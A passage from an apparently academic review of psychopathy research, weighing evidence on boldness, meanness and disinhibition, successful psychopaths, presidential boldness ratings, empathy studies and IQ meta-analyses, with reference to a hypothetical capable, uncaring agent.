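Outside these groups, the link looks too weak to make a capable psychopath nearly impossible. In Patrick's data, meanness correlated about .4 with disinhibition. If both traits follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people who are 1.5 standard deviations above average in meanness are less disinhibited than the average person. Imperfect questionnaires probably make the correlation look smaller than it is, but even with a true correlation of .6, about one in eight would be less disinhibited than average. The callous-conning prisoners in Berlin also support this, since they had no more trouble with education and work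 than ordinary offenders did.

Some philosophers who follow Watson accept that the two failings can occur separately. Garcia describes Varga's proposal that psychopaths who stay out of prison have much the same emotional deficits as those who are imprisoned, but more reflective self-control. If Varga is right, a capable psychopath is possible, and Watson's hypothesis describes only unsuccessful psychopaths. Garcia disagrees and suspects that the two groups differ in how badly their emotions are impaired.

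The most useful test is whether callous people look after themselves worse than other people who are equally impulsive. Suppose that meanness correlates .20 with unpaid debts, disinhibition correlates .50 with them, and the two traits correlate .40 with each other. The overlap between the traits would by itself produce a correlation of .40 × .50, or .20, between meanness and debt. This would account for the whole correlation, so among equally disinhibited people, the meaner ones would have no more debts than the rest. If meanness instead correlated .40 with debt, a correlation of about .25 would remain after adjusting for disinhibition, and callousness itself would seem to contribute to debt.

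A disadvantage of this kind would support Damasio's mechanism, in which a lack of feeling harms judgment even in people who are not especially impulsive. Finding no disadvantage would not refute Watson outright. If impulsiveness is a sign of an inability to stand back, comparing equally impulsive people also removes most of the difference in that inability, which is the supposed common cause. But it would mean that callous people who are not impulsive manage their own affairs as well as anyone else, and the correlation between meanness and disinhibition suggests that such people are not especially rare. Researchers have some of the evidence they need from laboratory tests of planning and self-control, and from experiments on how people learn from punishment and value future rewards.

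## The view that only part of psychopathy fits, and the dispute over boldness

A third view is that psychopathy combines separate traits, only some of which fit the comparison. An agent that does not care about others must be callous, but it need not be impulsive, and impulsiveness would make it less capable. On this view, the ruthlessness and short-sightedness of the man who robbed a petrol station to save himself a walk came from different traits, and only his ruthlessness is relevant.

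Lilienfeld and colleagues argue that psychopathy is a compound of traits. They list nine causes that researchers have proposed for psychopathy as a whole, including a high threshold for fear, weak empathy and poor executive function, and suspect that each explains only part of it. They draw on the psychologist Kurt Lewin's contrast between Aristotle, who thought a boulder fell quickly because heaviness was part of its nature, and Galileo, who explained boulders and feathers by the same laws of motion. Like Galileo, they want a general explanation, and they look for it in ordinary personality traits that everyone has to some degree. If they are right, there is less reason to look for a single defect that makes psychopaths neglect both others and themselves, as Watson suspected.

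### The triarchic model

The best-known compound is the triarchic model, which Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009) set out in *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*. Its three components are boldness, meanness and disinhibition, which Patrick's questionnaire scores separately. In this model, boldness includes staying focused under threat and recovering quickly from stress, and is a fairly benign result of a fearless temperament. The model extends an earlier "dual-process" theory, in which psychopathy arises when a bold temperament happens to coincide with a separate tendency towards disinhibited behaviour.

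Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues (2012) argue in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy* that boldness produces the full clinical picture of psychopathy only in someone who is also mean, disinhibited or both. A kind and careful test pilot is therefore bold without being psychopathic. A bold, mean man with good self-control would qualify as a psychopath, as would a bold, disinhibited man who is not especially mean, but only the first is close to a capable agent that does not care about others.

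Each component has critics who would drop it. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite researchers who regard disinhibition as only a correlate or consequence of psychopathy. If those researchers are right, a patient and callous man could be a complete psychopath. Lilienfeld and colleagues also point out that Cleckley's typical psychopath was not extremely mean. Psychologists have argued most about boldness, partly because of its supposed role in success.

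### Three accounts of the successful psychopath

The phrase "successful psychopath" can mean someone who stays out of prison or someone who reaches a high position. In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) point out that earlier research, apart from one study of corporate professionals, dealt almost entirely with people who had committed few offences or escaped detection. Psychologists explain such people in three main ways.

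The simplest explanation for successful psychopaths is that they have the same traits as psychopaths in prison, but in a milder form, as the common label "subclinical" suggests. If so, success should decline as psychopathy scores rise, and successful psychopaths should be less callous as well as less impulsive. They would then be weak evidence of what a thoroughly uncaring agent could do.

Another explanation is that intelligence or self-control restrains the traits. Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues mention descriptions of successful psychopaths whose largely intact executive function lets them channel antisocial tendencies into acceptable outlets. Varga's proposal about reflective self-control is a version of this explanation. If it is right, successful psychopaths would be as callous as those in prison and feel the same temptations, but would do better on tests of intelligence or executive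 function. This account is the most favourable to the comparison with a capable, uncaring agent, because it does not suppose that successful psychopaths are any less callous.

Under the triarchic model, successful psychopaths may instead have a different mix of traits, with a lot of boldness and little disinhibition. If so, boldness should correlate with success even among people who are not callous, and the success of bold psychopaths would reveal little about callousness.

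| Account | Callousness of successful psychopaths, compared with unsuccessful ones | Boldness | Disinhibition | Intelligence or self-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder dose | lower | lower | lower | no particular difference |
| Traits held in check | the same | the same | equally strong urges, less often acted on | higher |
| Different mix | no firm prediction | higher | lower | no difference needed beyond low disinhibition |

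The last two accounts are hard to tell apart in practice, because a man who controls strong urges and a man who has few of them will both report little impulsive behaviour. The two men should differ when drink or exhaustion weakens their control. If self-control explains a psychopath's success, he should then behave much more like psychopaths in prison.

Some evidence counts against the milder-dose account. *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network* (Miller and Lynam, 2011) describes a study by Mullins-Sweatt and colleagues in which psychologists and lawyers rated the personalities of successful psychopaths. These people differed from criminal psychopaths mainly in being more conscientious, but were still markedly antagonistic, with low ratings for straightforwardness, trust, modesty and tender-mindedness. This profile is roughly meanness without disinhibition,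 and it matches the capable, uncaring agent better than boldness does. But the ratings may partly reflect a stereotype, because the phrase "successful psychopath" suggests someone ruthless and organised.

### Miller and Lynam's case against boldness

Miller and Lynam argue that boldness is not part of psychopathy. They pooled 61 samples from 49 publications that reported scores on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI) or estimated them from other questionnaires. The PPI's fearless dominance factor is the usual measure of boldness. The table gives the average correlations for this factor and for self-centred impulsivity, the PPI's other main factor.

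| Measure | Fearless dominance | Self-centred impulsivity |
|---|---|---|
| Other psychopathy measures: total | .16 | .51 |
| Other psychopathy measures: Factor 1 | .23 | .38 |
| Other psychopathy measures: Factor 2 | .07 | .56 |
| Antisocial behaviour | .12 | .36 |
| Aggression | -.04 | .42 |
| Substance use | .07 | .26 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | .07 | .53 |
| Anxiety | -.35 | .25 |
| Neuroticism (proneness to negative feelings) | -.50 | .30 |
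| Extraversion | .50 | -.11 |
| Agreeableness | -.10 | -.49 |
| Conscientiousness | .00 | -.51 |
| Empathy | -.09 | -.23 |

Fearless dominance and self-centred impulsivity correlated only .05, although they belong to the same questionnaire. People high in self-centred impulsivity are disagreeable, careless and aggressive, like the psychopaths described in studies of prisoners. People high in fearless dominance are mostly calm and outgoing. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone above average in fearless dominance has about a 54 per cent chance of being above average in antisocial behaviour, compared with 62 per cent for someone above average in self-centred impulsivity.

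Miller and Lynam conclude that fearless dominance measures "stable extraversion", the personality of someone sociable, cheerful and hard to upset. They find that its correlates resemble those of happiness and self-esteem more than those of psychopathy. They would accept that some psychopaths have it, but not that it is a sign of psychopathy in its own right.

Miller and Lynam also reject the suggestion that fearless dominance measures Cleckley's "mask of sanity". Cleckley believed that the psychopath's charm hid a severe disturbance. They argue that fearless dominance is almost unrelated to self-centred impulsivity, so most bold people have little disturbance to hide, and their calm is simply good adjustment. They add that Cleckley discussed 11 conditions that a doctor might confuse with psychopathy, and that being successful and mentally healthy was not one of them.

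Finally, they challenge David Lykken's theory that fearlessness is the root of psychopathy. Parents commonly use punishment to teach restraint, and a fearless child is hard to teach that way. Lykken thought such a child might still grow up to be a hero if his parents managed to teach him restraint, but that with typical parenting he was more likely than other children to turn out badly. Fearless people should therefore be more antisocial on average. The correlations of .12 with antisocial behaviour and -.04 with aggression give that prediction little support.

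This evidence makes it hard to treat boldness as a form of callousness. Across six samples totalling 1,535 people, boldness had a correlation of only -.09 with empathy, so bold people described themselves as almost as empathic as everyone else. The analysis is less informative about callous people. Miller and Lynam regret that researchers often leave out the PPI's separate coldheartedness scale, but their own table of averages covers only the two factors and the total score. By their account, self-centred impulsivity captures both meanness and disinhibition, so we cannot tell from its correlation of -.51 with conscientiousness whether mean people are careless or only impulsive people are.

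### The reply by Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues

Both sides had questionnaires to defend. Lilienfeld had helped to create the PPI and Patrick the triarchic measure, while Miller and Lynam had worked on a rival questionnaire, the Elemental Psychopathy Assessment. In their reply, Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues accuse Miller and Lynam of something close to circular reasoning. They argue that if psychopathy is harmful by definition, any part of a questionnaire that is associated with good adjustment must be measuring something else, whatever the data show.

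They compare psychopathy with hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy that can develop into mania. One questionnaire about hypomanic thinking has items on feeling successful and free of fear. People who score high on these items report more hypomanic symptoms (a correlation of .26) but also more well-being (.29), and nobody proposes to drop the items for that reason. The comparison shows that a disorder can have pleasant or useful features, but not that boldness is such a feature of psychopathy. Fearless dominance also correlates less strongly with other measures of psychopathy (.16) than those items do with hypomanic symptoms (.26).

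However, the correlations behind the .16 average vary widely between measures. In five studies with 1,274 participants, fearless dominance correlated .53 with the interpersonal and emotional half of the second version of the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP), and .40 with its impulsive and antisocial half. Its correlations with the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (LSRP) are weak or negligible, probably because the LSRP leaves out the boldness that the SRP partly captures. Even the Elemental Psychopathy Assessment correlated between .46 and .57 with fearless dominance in three studies by Miller and Lynam's own group. How strongly boldness correlates with psychopathy therefore depends on how much boldness the psychopathy questionnaire includes. This weakens Miller and Lynam's argument from low correlations, but it gives no independent reason to count boldness as part of psychopathy.

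Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues also cite Cleckley in support of their view. He wrote that everything about the typical psychopath was "likely to suggest desirable and superior human qualities", and his criteria include charm and an absence of nervousness. Several psychiatrists and psychologists before and after him described psychopaths as poised and free of anxiety. According to the reply, Miller and Lynam's unpleasant and reckless psychopath would make a "spectacularly unsuccessful con artist". Both sides are partly right about what Cleckley meant. He thought psychopaths looked healthy but led disastrous lives. His account therefore supports boldness as one part of psychopathy, but not the idea of a psychopath who prospers because of it.

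Much of the disagreement is about how boldness interacts with other traits. *Interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing*, by Weiss and colleagues (2019), describes the defenders' idea that boldness hides dishonesty and callousness, which helps a psychopath gain access to people, deceive them and avoid detection. If this is right, boldness should matter most in people who are also mean or disinhibited. Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues concede that published tests had found no such interaction between the PPI's two factors, whether on diagnoses, personality or bodily responses. Studies often need very large samples to detect interactions, so the idea could still be true. But if there is no interaction, boldness is just a separate trait that some psychopaths also have.

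### Does boldness separate psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder?

The best argument for including boldness is that it distinguishes some psychopaths from ordinary persistent offenders. Many psychologists divide psychopaths into two types. Primary psychopaths lack anxiety, guilt and empathy. Secondary psychopaths are equally antisocial, but they are anxious and impulsive and can feel guilt and empathy. Only primary psychopaths, then, could model an agent that does not care about others.

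Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2010 study by Poythress and colleagues, in which all the offenders met the criteria for antisocial personality disorder. Offenders classed as primary psychopaths scored higher on fearless dominance, a measure of boldness, than those without psychopathy (*d* = .73). The average primary psychopath was bolder than about 77 per cent of the non-psychopathic group. The difference between primary and secondary psychopaths was smaller (*d* = .58). In an earlier study of prisoners, an emotionally stable group who were psychopathic by the PCL-R were also bolder than an aggressive psychopathic group (*d* = .88) and non-psychopathic prisoners (*d* = .73).

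Part of this result comes from the method. Poythress and colleagues formed their groups partly by trait anxiety and avoidance of danger, and fearless dominance largely means being low in both, so a group of calm risk-takers was bound to score high on it. The reply gives a reasonable answer, which is that the inventory's social influence scale covers neither anxiety nor danger but still separated primary psychopaths from non-psychopathic offenders with a *d* of .64. Boldness therefore seems to mark one kind of psychopath, but it does not mark psychopathy in general, because secondary psychopaths have less of it.

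The same finding is a problem for anyone who explains success by boldness. These bold men were all offenders, and the emotionally stable psychopaths were in prison. Their calm and charm had not kept them out, presumably because they were also disinhibited or had lived in ways that were risky even for bold people.

Boldness is linked to some harmful behavior. In a small study of offenders, fearless dominance correlated .26 with self-reported aggression for gain, but its link with angry, reactive aggression was too weak to be reliable. Bold people also report more functional impulsivity, which means acting quickly when it is useful to do so, and this could be an advantage to a manipulator. Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues also dispute the view that boldness is only cheerfulness. The startle reflex is normally stronger when someone is looking at a threat. They combined six studies of this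 reflex and found a correlation of -.17 with fearless dominance, while Miller and Lynam had found -.05 in three of those studies. Bold people seem to react a little less to danger. Even so, Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues agree in their reply that the typical high scorer is "not especially disagreeable, impulsive, manipulative, or callous".

Psychologists still disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy. *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* (2025) rearranges the items of Patrick's own questionnaire to fit the four facets of the PCL-R, none of which is boldness. The four factors in *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* (2026) are boldness, emotional deficits, manipulative dealings with others and disinhibition.

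The choice of psychopathy measure affects what studies find. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* (2025), a meta-analysis, compared measures by how much they contain of the three triarchic traits, boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Measures with more boldness had a weaker link with sexual aggression, while those with more meanness or disinhibition had a stronger one. The result for meanness did not hold without the studies of child molestation.

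### Boldness in the White House

The most famous evidence that boldness is an advantage comes from a study of American presidents by Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues. They used an existing survey in which 121 biographers, journalists and scholars completed a 596-item questionnaire on one or more of the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush. The experts described each man as he was in the five years before he took office. The questionnaire included a standard personality inventory, from which the researchers estimated fearless dominance, impulsive antisociality (an older name for self-centred impulsivity) and equivalents of PCL-R Factors 1 and 2. The experts did not know that anyone would use their answers to measure psychopathy.

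The researchers measured performance using a 2009 poll of 62 historians by the broadcaster C-SPAN, a 2010 poll of 238 historians by Siena College, a composite of 12 surveys of presidential greatness and two British polls. They also looked at matters of record such as re-election, landslide victories and impeachment resolutions.

Bolder presidents got higher ratings overall, and especially for persuasiveness, handling crises, setting an agenda and dealing with Congress. They did not get higher ratings for integrity or moral authority, and they were no more likely to win re-election. Most of the effects accounted for 3 to 6 per cent of the variation. For overall performance in the C-SPAN poll the figure was 3.6 per cent, equivalent to a correlation of about .19, which would give a bolder-than-average president about a 56 per cent chance of an above-average rating. The boldness ranking also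 shows that the link is loose. Theodore Roosevelt came first and William Howard Taft last, but Rutherford Hayes came fifth and Abraham Lincoln, whom historians usually place at or near the top for greatness, came 24th.

The results for the other traits bear more directly on callousness. Neither impulsive antisociality nor the Factor 1 estimate predicted overall performance, though both were associated with impeachment resolutions and a worse record of personal conduct. The researchers also estimated coldheartedness, but they report the results only in a footnote. It had no clear relation to most of the ratings, but colder presidents were rated lower on pursuing equal justice and on ability to compromise. As far as callousness can be estimated from biographers' answers, it had no clear effect on whether a president was great.

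Presidents scored higher than ordinary people on the Factor 1 estimate (*d* = .74) and on fearless dominance (*d* = .42), but barely differed from them on the impulsive traits. The Factor 1 difference is only weak evidence that manipulative and callous people are more likely to reach the top, because the inventory's comparison scores come from a form designed for friends, relatives and acquaintances, who may well judge more kindly than historians do.

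The findings on boldness have other weaknesses. The experts knew how each presidency had turned out, and may have remembered successful men as bolder than they were. The researchers reply that boldness also predicted things nobody would intuitively connect with it, such as good relations with Congress, and that the C-SPAN results held up when they excluded the eight historians who had also rated personality. But when they controlled for how long each president had served, the link between boldness and overall performance was no longer statistically significant in any of the four sets of ratings they checked. They consider this test too strict, because long service is itself closely tied to high ratings. The link also disappeared when they controlled for an established formula that predicts greatness from six facts, including years in office, war and assassination, though boldness was still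 linked to persuasiveness and crisis management. Six of the presidents had only one rater, but leaving them out made the main results slightly stronger.

The study therefore gives modest support to the idea that boldness helps political leaders and hardly any to the idea that psychopathy does, as Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues acknowledge. Theodore Roosevelt was far above the presidential average for boldness but only slightly above it for impulsive antisociality, and they do not regard him as a psychopath.

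### What depends on the answer

If boldness is not part of psychopathy, the questionnaire data contain little evidence of well-adjusted psychopaths, because the remaining traits are associated with aggression, drug use and carelessness. If it is, some psychopathic people will look healthy and successful, but part of their success will be due to boldness, which involves little or no callousness.

A made-up example shows how much the definition of psychopathy matters. Suppose that meanness is unrelated to income, while boldness correlates .20 with it and disinhibition -.20. Suppose also that meanness correlates .20 with boldness and .40 with disinhibition, and that boldness and disinhibition are unrelated. Scores on a questionnaire that adds up boldness and meanness will then correlate about .13 with income. The correlation will be about -.12 if the questionnaire adds up meanness and disinhibition,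 and zero if it adds up all three. Researchers studying the same population could therefore report that psychopaths earn more than other people, less or the same, even though meanness is unrelated to income.

Agreeing on a definition of psychopathy would therefore not show whether a callous agent can be capable. A person can be bold and still care a great deal about others, or be callous and timid. If boldness and meanness correlate at .20, nearly two in five people who are 1.5 standard deviations above average in meanness would be less bold than the average person. The most relevant people for the comparison are those high in meanness and low in disinhibition, whatever their boldness, and a single psychopathy score does not identify them.

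Studies that separate the three traits are more useful. In *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms* (2025), boldness predicted better mood and less distress, but also more substance use and antisocial behaviour. Disinhibition predicted every kind of symptom in the study, and meanness predicted none. We would expect this if callous people were harmed by the disinhibition that often accompanies callousness, and not by callousness itself. But people without symptoms may still be bad at pursuing their aims, and a high meanness score does not by itself prove that someone lacks concern for others.

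## Do people high in psychopathy lack concern for others?

Callousness is part of the definition of psychopathy, but that is not enough to conclude that psychopathic people do not care about others. Raters score a prisoner as callous based on his record and his manner in an interview. When psychologists test psychopathic people's empathy directly, the results are much less clear.

### Knowing, sharing and caring

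"Empathy" can mean at least three things. Cognitive empathy is knowing what someone feels, as when a swindler notices that a widow is lonely. Psychologists call it theory of mind when it extends to beliefs and intentions. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as when her loneliness makes him feel low too. Empathic concern is caring about what the other person feels, as when he wants her to be less lonely for her own sake. Many studies count concern as part of affective empathy.

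People can be concerned for others without sharing their feelings, as when a surgeon works hard to end a patient's pain without feeling any of it. They can also be upset by someone's distress without being concerned for that person. A passenger upset by a crying baby, for example, may simply change seats. Psychopathy has to involve only a lack of concern to be comparable to an uncaring agent.

*Feeling, caring, knowing* reports how much boys said they would care about the results of an aggressive act, including the victim's feelings. Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than autistic boys or a comparison group did. When the aggression was deliberate and for gain, they also said they would care less about their own feelings, which fits Watson's suspicion that carelessness about others and carelessness about oneself occur together.

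### Empathy on questionnaires

*No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) pooled 72 articles covering 15,016 adults. The empathy studies all used the same questionnaire, on which people rate their own tendency to feel concern for others and to take other people's perspective. Psychopathy scores correlated -.29 with concern and -.22 with perspective taking. A correlation of -.29 means that someone above average in psychopathy has about a 59 per cent chance of being below average in concern. The results varied greatly with the trait and the instrument.

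| Psychopathy scale | Empathic concern | Perspective taking |
|---|---|---|
| Meanness (TriPM) | -.62 | -.47 |
| Coldheartedness (PPI) | -.51 | -.21 |
| Selfish and manipulative attitudes (LSRP) | -.49 | -.34 |
| Disinhibition (TriPM) | -.17 | -.30 |
| Boldness (TriPM) | -.14 | -.04 |
| Factor 1 (PCL) | -.02 | -.02 |
| Factor 2 (PCL) | .02 | -.08 |

People high in meanness report much less concern for others. If both traits follow a bell curve, only about one in eight people who are 1.5 standard deviations above average in meanness would have more concern than the average person. But some of the correlation between meanness and low concern arises because the questions used to measure them are much the same.

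More surprisingly, offenders whom trained raters scored as cold and remorseless on the checklist described themselves as no less concerned about others than other offenders did. This result comes from only six studies, and the margin of error for Factor 1 runs from -.29 to .26, so a moderate link could still exist. The men may also have lied or had an inflated view of their own kindness. Research on young people gives this some support. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reports that psychopathic traits had little or no link with poor cognitive empathy when young people rated themselves, and the strongest link when parents or teachers rated them. But a teacher who finds a boy callous may rate him poorly on everything, including empathy, which could inflate the link.

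A larger meta-analysis, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), separates psychopathy from ordinary antisocial behaviour. It combined 477 records covering 142,692 people and reported differences between groups as *g*, a measure similar to *d*.

| Group | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in psychopathy | -0.40 | -0.22 |
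| Antisocial | -0.11 | -0.43 |

Antisocial people in general seem to have trouble understanding others, while psychopathic people mainly differ in sharing others' feelings less. The gap in affective empathy is modest, at 0.40 standard deviations, so about 34 per cent of the more psychopathic group would have more affective empathy than the average member of the comparison group.

### Tests with right answers

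Psychologists can test cognitive empathy without relying on self-description. They show people photographs of eyes and ask what the person pictured is thinking or feeling, or tell a story and ask whether someone in it has made a social blunder. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies of such tasks, with 7,463 participants, and found a correlation of only -.126 between performance and psychopathic traits. Someone above average in psychopathy would have about a 54 per cent chance of scoring below average on the tasks. The link was about as weak for tasks about feelings as for tasks about beliefs. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* found no reliable link between PCL-R totals and scores on the eyes test.

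Self-reports of empathy can differ sharply from test results. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, psychopathic traits correlated -.54 with self-reported cognitive empathy but had no significant link with cognitive empathy on a test. People with more psychopathic traits had lower affective empathy on both measures. One explanation for the gap in cognitive empathy is that psychopathic people can work out what others feel when a test requires it but seldom bother otherwise, and the questionnaire reflects what they usually do.

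### Taking another's view on request

Lindsey Drayton and colleagues tested this explanation in 2018 on 106 men in a high-security prison. The men saw pictures of a figure in a room with dots on the walls. The figure could not see some of the dots. On each trial, the men judged how many dots either they or the figure could see. Most people are slower to report their own count when the figure sees a different number, because they register its viewpoint without meaning to.

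Men with higher PCL-R scores were slowed less by the figure's viewpoint. But when asked to take that viewpoint, psychopathic men did so accurately, and their own view interfered no more than it did for other men. Arielle Baskin-Sommers, one of the researchers, said that psychopaths seem to consider other people's thoughts only when doing so serves a specific goal (Medical Xpress, 2018). The men least affected by the figure also tended to have more assault charges.

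The dots task measures attention to what someone can see, which is very different from concern for them. A figure facing a wall may also direct attention to that wall much as an arrow would. If so, psychopathic men may just be hard to distract in general.

*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (Shane and Groat, 2018) describes a 2013 experiment in which Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of people watching others in pain. When they simply watched, the more psychopathic participants had weaker responses in areas associated with emotion, including the insula and anterior cingulate cortex. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers told participants to try to feel more for the people in pain. Arbuckle and Shane got a similar result with 22 parolees.

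Shane and Groat wondered whether these people had felt more or had only thought harder about the pain, so they tested emotion in general. They studied 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. Each participant saw 54 unpleasant pictures and 18 neutral ones, with instructions to watch naturally or to increase or decrease any emotion. The high scorers responded less than the others when they just watched, but when they tried to increase their emotion, both their responses and their own ratings of how much they felt rose.

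Instructions do not always produce a normal response. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* describes a larger experiment in which Decety and colleagues asked 121 imprisoned men to imagine either themselves or someone else in a painful situation. Psychopathic men responded normally when they imagined their own pain, but showed activity in fewer brain areas than other men when they imagined another person's. Among the psychopathic men, those with higher Factor 1 scores had more activity in the ventral striatum, an area associated with reward. That area responds to many things, so the activity is not good evidence that they enjoyed the thought. The two sets of results may differ because trying to feel more for someone differs from imagining how they feel, though samples this small also give erratic results.

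Someone who can produce a feeling on request does not necessarily care about others. These experiments are evidence that psychopaths can respond to other people's suffering, but they don't show how often psychopaths do so without being asked.

### Moral wrongs and broken conventions

Another line of research uses the task Nichols relied on, which asks people to distinguish moral offences from breaches of convention. James Blair gave it to psychopathic offenders in 1995. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that they were too strict about conventions, tending to say that breaking one, like committing a moral offence, was wrong even if an authority allowed it. If Nichols is right that a weak response to victims' suffering explains this result, it is indirect evidence that these men lacked concern.

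But Blair's sample was small, and a prisoner who wants to look reformed has a reason to condemn everything. Aharoni's team tried to discourage such strategic answers in their 2012 study, *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, by making 109 offenders classify each act as a moral or a conventional wrong. They found no link between total psychopathy scores and how well people did, although some individual facets of psychopathy did predict performance.

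*Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (2010) reports a similar result for teenagers. Under normal rules, 45 boys with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional offences as well as 39 with low scores. However, the high scorers tended to consider both kinds of offence more permissible. They apparently understood the distinction but cared less about breaking the rules, which makes them closer to the capable, uncaring agent than Blair's participants, who confused the two kinds of offence.

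### The sceptics

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks researchers have been looking for a deficit that mostly does not exist. In 2020 he, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argued that the evidence for a missing conscience was weak. In 2025 they and Sonya McLaren reviewed 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklists. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises the results. Of 1,672 reported effects, 182 were statistically significant and the other 89 per cent were null. The reviewers concluded that there was little evidence of a difference in the capacity for empathy among people with high scores.

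A count of null results can mislead when studies are small. Song and colleagues calculated that the typical study in their meta-analysis had only about a 22 per cent chance of detecting the average link they found. If there were no links at all, about 5 per cent of results would be significant by chance. Larsen's 11 per cent lies between these figures, which suggests that any link is weak or limited to certain measures. This comparison is rough, because many of the results came from the same people and the studies left a good deal unreported.

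The sceptics also have stronger evidence from this review. High-powered studies produced null results more often (89.3 per cent) than low-powered ones (81.5 per cent), even though they should be better at detecting a real effect. Some of the positive findings in the literature are therefore probably flukes or products of flexible analysis.

However, many of the tests in the review measure how well people recognise emotions in faces or videos. A callous person could do this as well as anyone, so null results on these tests are weak evidence about concern. The null results for affective empathy are stronger evidence, and they are consistent with the near-zero checklist correlations that Burghart and Mier found.

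Larsen's wider target is the use of the diagnosis in court. Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, argues that it should no longer shape legal outcomes. The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About 'Psychopaths'?* (2025), an interview with him, covers several of his complaints:

- In his reading of the research, prisoners with high scores were not significantly more likely to reoffend after release.
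- More than a hundred brain-imaging studies revealed no consistent pattern, and few properly allowed for head injuries, drug use or solitary confinement.
- The belief that treatment makes psychopaths worse comes from a 1992 study of a Canadian institution where staff stripped patients naked, shut them in closets for days and gave them hallucinogens.

The criticism of the imaging studies also applies to the experiments on pain and emotion. In Shane and Groat's sample, for example, all 15 high scorers had a substance use disorder, though so did nearly everyone else. The claim about reoffending is more doubtful. Larsen and his co-authors themselves cite meta-analyses in which checklist scores correlated at best moderately with such outcomes, and a moderate correlation is still useful.

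The forensic psychologist Henry Richards told The Marshall Project that Larsen ignores a lot of nuance and has no convincing alternative explanation of why a few people commit so many crimes. *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, a reply from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that researchers have measured traits such as empathy too narrowly. Some evidence supports this. In *Eye contact during live social interaction in incarcerated psychopathic offenders*, prisoners with higher scores on the affective facet made less eye contact in a real conversation, with correlations of about -.4, far stronger than those on most laboratory tests. But people who make little eye contact may still care about others, and defenders of the diagnosis who blame the tests will eventually have to produce better ones.

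In *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (2026), the essayist Jeannette Cooperman concludes that if psychopathic offenders have a normal capacity for empathy, as the sceptics claim, then the people we call evil know exactly what their victims feel and still do not care. That would make them more like a capable, uncaring agent. Her conclusion does not quite follow, because a man who hurts someone may feel some concern that anger or greed outweighs.

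### Less concern, or none

The evidence fits reduced concern better than absent concern. Burghart and Mier discuss a theory that psychopathic people can feel for others but have to make a deliberate effort, and rarely do so because it does not help them get what they want. This would explain why they do better when a researcher asks them to try. It would also make their concern unreliable, since a victim cannot instruct them to make that effort. Nobody has shown that most high scorers feel nothing for anyone, though the averages in these studies could hide a few who do.

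A person with no concern for others' welfare may still be far from indifferent to them. He may want company, admiration or revenge, all of which require other people. A wish for company might lead him to treat his friends well, as the callous students did in Osumi and Ohira's games. Resentment can lead him to treat people badly. The primary psychopaths in Koenigs's experiment gave up money to punish someone who had made them an unfair offer. An agent that was indifferent to other people would have taken the money.

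## Psychopathy and measured intelligence

Fictional psychopaths are often brilliant, like Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*. Cleckley encouraged this idea by calling the psychopath "usually more clever than the average person", judged by either tests or conversation (quoted in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*). Hare and Neumann later saw little reason to think psychopathic people are especially intelligent. Since then, three meta-analyses have pooled studies that measured both psychopathy and intelligence, and none supports Cleckley's claim.

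### Three meta-analyses

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposing hypotheses about how intelligence relates to the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people are more likely to be exploitative, perhaps because they can better avoid the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others because they cannot get what they want in more acceptable ways.

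O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples from 39 articles, with 10,313 people, nearly all in the United States or Canada. The most common intelligence test was the Wonderlic, a short test that employers use, and six studies used college entrance exams. The average correlations with intelligence were between -.05 and .03 for the three dark triad traits, which supports neither hypothesis. But O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, because the dark triad is a theory about ordinary people, so they missed most people with very high psychopathy scores.

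*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) put these groups back in. It covered 94 studies of psychopathy and related disorders, which yielded 105 correlations between psychopathy and IQ. Those correlations came from 27,094 people, according to an earlier version, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018). About half the correlations used the Wechsler scales, the best-known IQ tests, and 64 used some version of Hare's checklist. The average correlation was -.07 overall, -.12 for verbal tests and -.05 for non-verbal tests.

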